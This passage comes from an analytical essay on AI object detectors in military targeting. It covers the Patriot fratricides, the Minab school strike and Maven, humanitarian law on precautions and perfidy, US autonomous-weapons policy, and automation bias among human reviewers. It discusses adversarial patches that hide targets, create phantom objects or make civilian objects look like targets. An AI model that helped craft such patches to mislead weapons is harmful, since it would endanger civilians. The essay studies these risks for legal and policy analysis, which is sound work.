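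The Patriot cases more closely resemble a detector's mistakes. Britain's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because the criteria for that class were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed as well, and the crew had about a minute to decide. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes the second shootdown as a response to a false missile track, probably caused by interference between radars. Because the system was set to fire automatically, it launched when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and the interceptors hit the F/A-18. The false track was like a phantom object, except that no attacker had created it.

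These shootdowns also show how quickly the threshold for air defense can change. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so 69% of its reports would be correct. That is well above a 5% threshold, but that threshold was set for cases where a false detection would only waste an interceptor, and here each false missile would be an aircraft with a crew on board.

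In Kabul, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before killing ten civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The car was real, and people had loaded it with real containers, which held water. A no-phantom guarantee would have held throughout, because it ensures only that a box labeled "car" contains a car.

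### What the Minab strike shows about verification

The school in Minab was also a real building. It stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation. For years, satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. According to officials, the investigation also identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

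O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a figure of at least 175 from Iranian authorities.

Accounts differ on how much software is to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and according to the article, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

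According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent data. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for a check it had not been assigned.

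The public evidence suggests that a second review adds little if it uses the same record as the first, however many people sign off. Someone needed to compare the record with a recent image. A detector could have helped by picking out the playground, but neither guarantee covers an old database entry.

### What the law requires before an attack

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong, or if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

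Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools, are similarly presumed not to be contributing to military action when there is doubt.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Human Rights Watch argues that the US military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions in Minab, even if nobody deliberately targeted a school.

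None of these rules gives a percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is too much. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the likely harm. Their view resembles the formula for the threshold, but the formula can't replace the law. A commander who gave little weight to foreign civilians could calculate a threshold of 10% for a house, but the presumption would still apply.

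Weapons that intercept missiles raise fewer of these problems. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, write that purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are not considered problematic. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason for caution, because a system meant to destroy missiles killed three airmen when it misclassified their aircraft as missiles.

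### Who answers when a patch misleads a weapon?

Deceiving the enemy is usually lawful. Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting them to believe that the law protects someone or something. The standard example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that warring parties accepted special protection for certain symbols because unlimited deception would leave everyone worse off.

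A patch that hides a tank works like camouflage, and one that creates a phantom tank in an empty field works like a decoy, so both look like lawful ruses. A patch that makes a detector label a tank "ambulance" is harder to classify. If the crew ambushes soldiers who trusted the detector, the result resembles perfidy. But a person looking at the tank would see no red cross, and it is unclear whether deceiving only the software counts as inviting an enemy's trust.

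The hardest case is a patch that makes a civilian object look like a target. Suppose an army sticks one on a school bus, and the enemy attacks the bus because its drone reports a tank. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2024), Kwik asks whether the army that caused the mistake or the enemy that fired the weapon has the legal duties of an attacker, and proposes an answer based on foreseeable harm. The article covers anti-AI countermeasures in general, which he calls "adversarials".

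A test of foreseeable harm would treat the examples differently. An army that put the patch on the bus could foresee that it would draw fire onto the passengers, and it would be odd if that army escaped responsibility because the enemy fired. A patch on an empty road far from any town creates little foreseeable danger to civilians. In an intermediate case, an army might create a phantom tank beside an apartment block without wanting anyone to attack the building. Article 58 requires defenders to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible, and a phantom next to their homes puts them at greater risk.

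Foreseeability also depends on what the army knows about the enemy's software. A pattern that hides a vehicle from one model may make another model misclassify it, and the army can rarely test its patches on the enemy's detector.

The side using the detector must still do what is feasible to verify the target, and the danger of patches has been public for years. If it could have looked at the bus through an ordinary camera and didn't, it would find it hard to blame the patch alone.

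The law on countermeasures against military AI is still unsettled. Kwik, in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, notes that few people had studied how such countermeasures interact with the rules on precautions and perfidy. Kwik has new funding to examine how the law regulates defenses against enemy AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026).

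### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

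Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version.

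The testing requirements are more specific. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon has to work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, which surely include printed patches. If it can't complete an engagement as its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for input.

A certificate could be useful evidence for such a test, since it covers every patch in the threat model, including patches designed after the test. But an evaluation that reports only certified recall leaves out phantom objects, which may be the more dangerous failure in a strike. The directive sets no maximum rate of false detections, so the officials who review the weapon must decide what rate is acceptable.

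The directive also treats the two cases at the start of this section differently. Senior officials generally must approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people.

Weapons that aren't formally autonomous can still depend on a detector's bounding boxes. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security asks what should happen if the formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives and the drones start searching for individual tanks. The drones could then target a phantom object that no operator selected.

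The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have been published. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A certificate can't show robustness in this sense, because it applies only within its threat model.

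In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned against changes that would shorten testing or limit human judgment. In questions published by his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon has studied the risk that enemies might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US basing rights. An enemy could try this with a phantom-object attack that led a US weapon to fire on a host country's civilians.

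Congress may turn some of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require testing against adaptive adversaries, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could show how often detectors report things that aren't there. But the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the tests. The House version of the bill was less specific, and in July it was uncertain whether the provisions would become law.

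### The case for putting hidden threats first

There are two good arguments for giving priority to the detection guarantee even in strikes. The first is that failing to detect a threat can also kill people. A missile launcher hidden by a patch may later destroy an apartment block, and soldiers who advance past a hidden tank may be killed. If missing a launcher is as bad as hitting the wrong truck, the threshold for engaging falls from 95% to 50%.

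This argument justifies searching harder for launchers, but it is a weaker reason to fire at doubtful ones. A commander who fears a hidden launcher can send another drone, warn nearby troops or move them. A false box does little harm here, so a detector used to prompt these responses should favor recall. The decision to fire can still use additional evidence and a higher threshold. The argument is strongest when there is no time for a second look, as in air defense.

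The other argument is that human confirmation will catch phantoms. A patch can make software report a tank where a person sees only a strange poster. A person also caught a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alert. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar, which didn't depend on the satellites, hadn't confirmed any.

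Many reviewers have neither. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students in a flight simulation used an automated aid that was usually right. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although their reliable instruments showed the error. If reviewers accepted every real vehicle and 65% of the false boxes in the drone survey with 200 phantoms, only 29% of the approved targets would be real. Students in a simulator aren't trained military analysts, so this figure is only a rough indication of the risk.

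Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were less likely to. Training may help, although a short introduction could make some users overconfident.

Reports from actual operations are also discouraging. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically in 2003 and that its operators had learned to trust the software. More recently, the Army targeter ended up clicking "accept" on Maven's suggestions. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI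 to identify militants and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Time pressure makes a careful check less likely. On the first day of the war on Iran, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each review may have taken longer than that, because planners can review targets in advance and in parallel. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, described the time for reviewing targets as "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes as a result.

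Human confirmation can therefore protect against phantoms, but how well it does so depends on how many false boxes the reviewers reject. In the drone survey with 200 phantoms, a reviewer who approved all 80 real vehicles could approve at most four of the 299 false boxes and still meet the 95% threshold. A military could measure its reviewers' rejection rate by adding known false boxes to their work, much as airport security adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.
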